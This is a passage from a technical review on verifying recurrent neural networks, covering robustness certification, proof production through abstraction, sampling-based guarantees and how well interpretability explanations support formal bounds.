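| tanh, pen strokes | 45 | 128 | 1 of 50 |
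| LSTM, digits | 2 | 8 | 38 of 49 |
| LSTM, digits | 7 | 32 | 8 of 50 |

These figures count only samples at the perturbation where the basic method first failed, so they aren't overall success rates. They show that the benefit shrinks as sequences get longer and networks get wider. Lin and Hong tested simple networks with up to 128 units on sequences of up to 45 steps, and LSTMs on sequences of up to seven steps.

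Longer sequences can be checked when the property is narrower. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) bounds how much a network's output can change relative to a change in its input. For 100 trained networks, the proved bound exceeded the largest value found by testing by less than 1% at sequence length 1 and by about 30% at lengths approaching 100. Some of that gap may arise because testing misses the worst sequences, which become harder to find as length increases.

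For some architectures, the computation needed for direct verification doesn't depend on input length. Xie and Alanwar studied Mamba and similar designs, in which each state variable decays by a factor computed from the input, not the state. Interval bounds on this kind of recurrence don't accumulate the error that makes them useless for LSTMs and GRUs. Xie and Alanwar could therefore compute bounds on the state that hold after any number of repetitions of a given passage, even if different words are replaced by synonyms each time.

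Xie and Alanwar trained small two-layer models on film reviews, with this guarantee as part of the training objective. Models of one design, a simplified GRU, correctly classified 83.7% of the unaltered reviews. For 72.2% of the reviews, Xie and Alanwar proved that the classification stays correct however many times the passage is repeated. Models trained in the ordinary way had no guarantees against synonym changes.

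The guarantee is narrow. No review could be certified when the text before it could be any sequence over a set of eight tokens. The models' time constants were also limited to 512 tokens, and no trace of the review was detectable in the state after 4,096 further tokens. For ordinary LSTMs and GRUs, CROWN gave useful bounds on the effect of changing a token 64 positions before the end, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute.

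### Proving the abstraction and the property separately

Any of these programs may contain errors, and a wrong "safe" result is worse than no answer. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can become very large, and existing tools don't produce them when the verifier works on a reduced network.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the proof that a network satisfies a property into two parts. The first shows that the original network satisfies the property if the reduced network does, and the second shows that the reduced network satisfies it.

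The reduction method, from the reachability toolbox CORA, removes units with similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. In the example, two units have a value of 0 and a third has a value between 0.09 and 0.11. They feed an output with weights of 1, 1 and −5, respectively. The method deletes all three and adds an unknown number between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. A checker can confirm this step by recomputing the interval and comparing the remaining weights with the original ones. The verifier Marabou then proves the property, treating the unknown number as an additional input.

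To save time, the procedure produces proofs only after the reduced network passes an ordinary check. If the check finds a violation that the original network doesn't have, the procedure restores some of the detail and checks again. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to have much smaller proofs, but they had not yet implemented or evaluated the scheme when they wrote the paper. The scheme also covers only feedforward networks.

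The same division would suit a recurrent network. The proof of the abstraction would consist of the inequalities for the region, λ and d, and the proof of the property would show that the reduced model never enters the enlarged unsafe set. Only the second proof changes from one property to the next, so the first, which takes more work, could be reused.

A checker could also use exact arithmetic, but the proof would usually still treat the network as a function of real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds every result. Xie and Alanwar therefore state that their certificates don't apply to networks run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A proof about the deployed network would also have to bound the rounding error and include it in d.

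### Guarantees from sampled transitions

When a proof is too expensive, sampling can still support a weaker guarantee. The survey by Samari and colleagues describes the scenario approach, which draws independent samples, enforces a condition on those samples only, and then limits how often the condition can fail elsewhere. With n fitted quantities, it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + n)

samples. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the condition fails with probability at most p for a new sample from the same distribution.

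If d is the only quantity we are fitting, a sharper formula in the survey gives 23,015 samples for p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. We can set d to the largest one-step error among those samples and be almost certain that at most 0.1% of transitions have a larger error. Fitting a more complicated function takes more data. A quadratic bisimulation function for a network with 10 variables and a model with two has 78 coefficients, and the general formula gives about 204,000 samples for the same p and β.

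Despite the high confidence, this is not a bound on d, because the errors in the 0.1% of exceptions may be of any size. The confidence concerns only the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. Even if the states along a run follow the sampling distribution, up to 17.5% of runs with 175 steps could include an exception. In a memory network, one such step may flip a stored bit. An adversary who chooses the inputs can also search for exceptions.

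Sampling whole runs instead of single transitions directly bounds the share of runs that end badly. This bound is often more useful, but it applies only to runs of the tested length and to inputs drawn in the same way.

Samari and colleagues also describe a method without exceptions. Like the earlier check of a neural network that serves as V, it combines a grid of samples with a limit on how fast the condition can vary, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their survey mainly covers systems with unknown equations, but a trained network's weights are available, so one can often compute a true upper limit on d, as described for linearizations.

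### What an explanation has to provide

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a network needs guarantees at all.

The reason to require a proof is that it exposes what an explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this into a practical test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used transformers, which aren't recurrent, but the test doesn't depend on the architecture. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then examined the weights and found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

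They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.31%. A proof that relies more heavily on the explanation takes 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

The length of the proof and the strength of its result measure how much an explanation captures. Anything the explanation doesn't cover must be set to its worst possible value, so a missing mechanism weakens the guarantee even if no test would have revealed it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations from any source because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that it has also worked for networks trained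 on modular addition and other group operations, where more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to using it on larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

Gross and colleagues also report the strongest evidence against making proof the standard. The part of the attention mechanism that depends on a number's position appeared unimportant, and removing it left accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%. A proof must still account for that part. Small unexplained terms accumulate across components, and allowing for their worst combination may make the guarantee useless even though that combination never occurs. Slow directions in a recurrent network may likewise make the bound d/(1 − λ) too large to be useful. A poor bound may therefore result from the method of proof rather than a fault in the explanation.

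Those who accept approximate explanations also support their position by arguing that knowing how a network works requires evidence about its internal mechanism, which agreement between outputs doesn't provide. Suppose a network holds the same value in two units and outputs their average, while the reduced model holds it in one variable. The network and the model are exactly bisimilar, but setting one of the network's units to zero halves its output, while setting the model's only variable to zero reduces its output to zero.

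Interventions test for such differences. *Causal abstraction*, the theory behind many of these tests, requires that a change to a variable in the explanation have the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applies interventions to a recurrent network trained on modular addition. The network's weights and activity contain a small set of Fourier frequencies, and changing the weights showed that accuracy depends on those frequencies. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not bound any trajectory.

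In neuroscience, there may not even be an output to compare. The units of a network and the neurons in a recording have no common coordinates, and the question is whether both use the same kind of dynamics. Dynamical similarity analysis was designed for this. It fits a linear rule to each system's recorded activity and measures how well a rotation or reflection can make the two rules agree. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the distance as

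min over C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

where A₁ and A₂ are the fitted rules and C is a rotation or reflection. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) contrasts it with two older measures that compare activity patterns as if they were static.

This distance ignores reflections, which helps when comparing brains and networks but makes it useless for checking safety. For example, two copies of x⁺ = 0.9x that start at 1 and −1 have a distance of zero because a reflection turns one into the other, although their states start 2 apart. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy, but the maps with slopes of 0.5 and 0.9 showed that conjugacy can't bound output differences by itself either.

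The evidence needed depends on the claim. To show that a network never produces an unsafe output, we need a bound over all allowed inputs, which neither interventions nor similar dynamics can replace. Compact proofs like those of Gross and colleagues don't meet this standard either, since a guarantee of 95.31% average accuracy doesn't establish what happens on the remaining inputs. If the claim is that a certain mechanism produces the behaviour, a small ε isn't enough, and interventions are better evidence.

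### When the network is itself a model

A network may be the system of interest itself, such as a classifier or a controller in use, or it may model another system, like the GRU that Bonassi and colleagues trained to imitate four water tanks. In the second case, a proof through the reduced model establishes a property of the GRU. Any conclusion about the tanks requires another relation, between the GRU and the tanks, whose precision must be added to ε.

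This relation is much harder to establish because nobody has exact equations for the tanks. The GRU's average fit of about 97% on test sequences does not bound its largest error. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system is still difficult to quantify. The grid method would require restarting the tanks from every combination of water levels on the grid, and the scenario approach would require many independent experiments. Both are realistic in a simulator but rarely with a physical machine.

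If the tanks may differ from the GRU by 0.05, reducing the other error from 0.003 to 0.001 hardly matters. When the network models a brain circuit, experimenters usually can't choose the starting state, and the evidence for the second relation is limited to the recordings they have.
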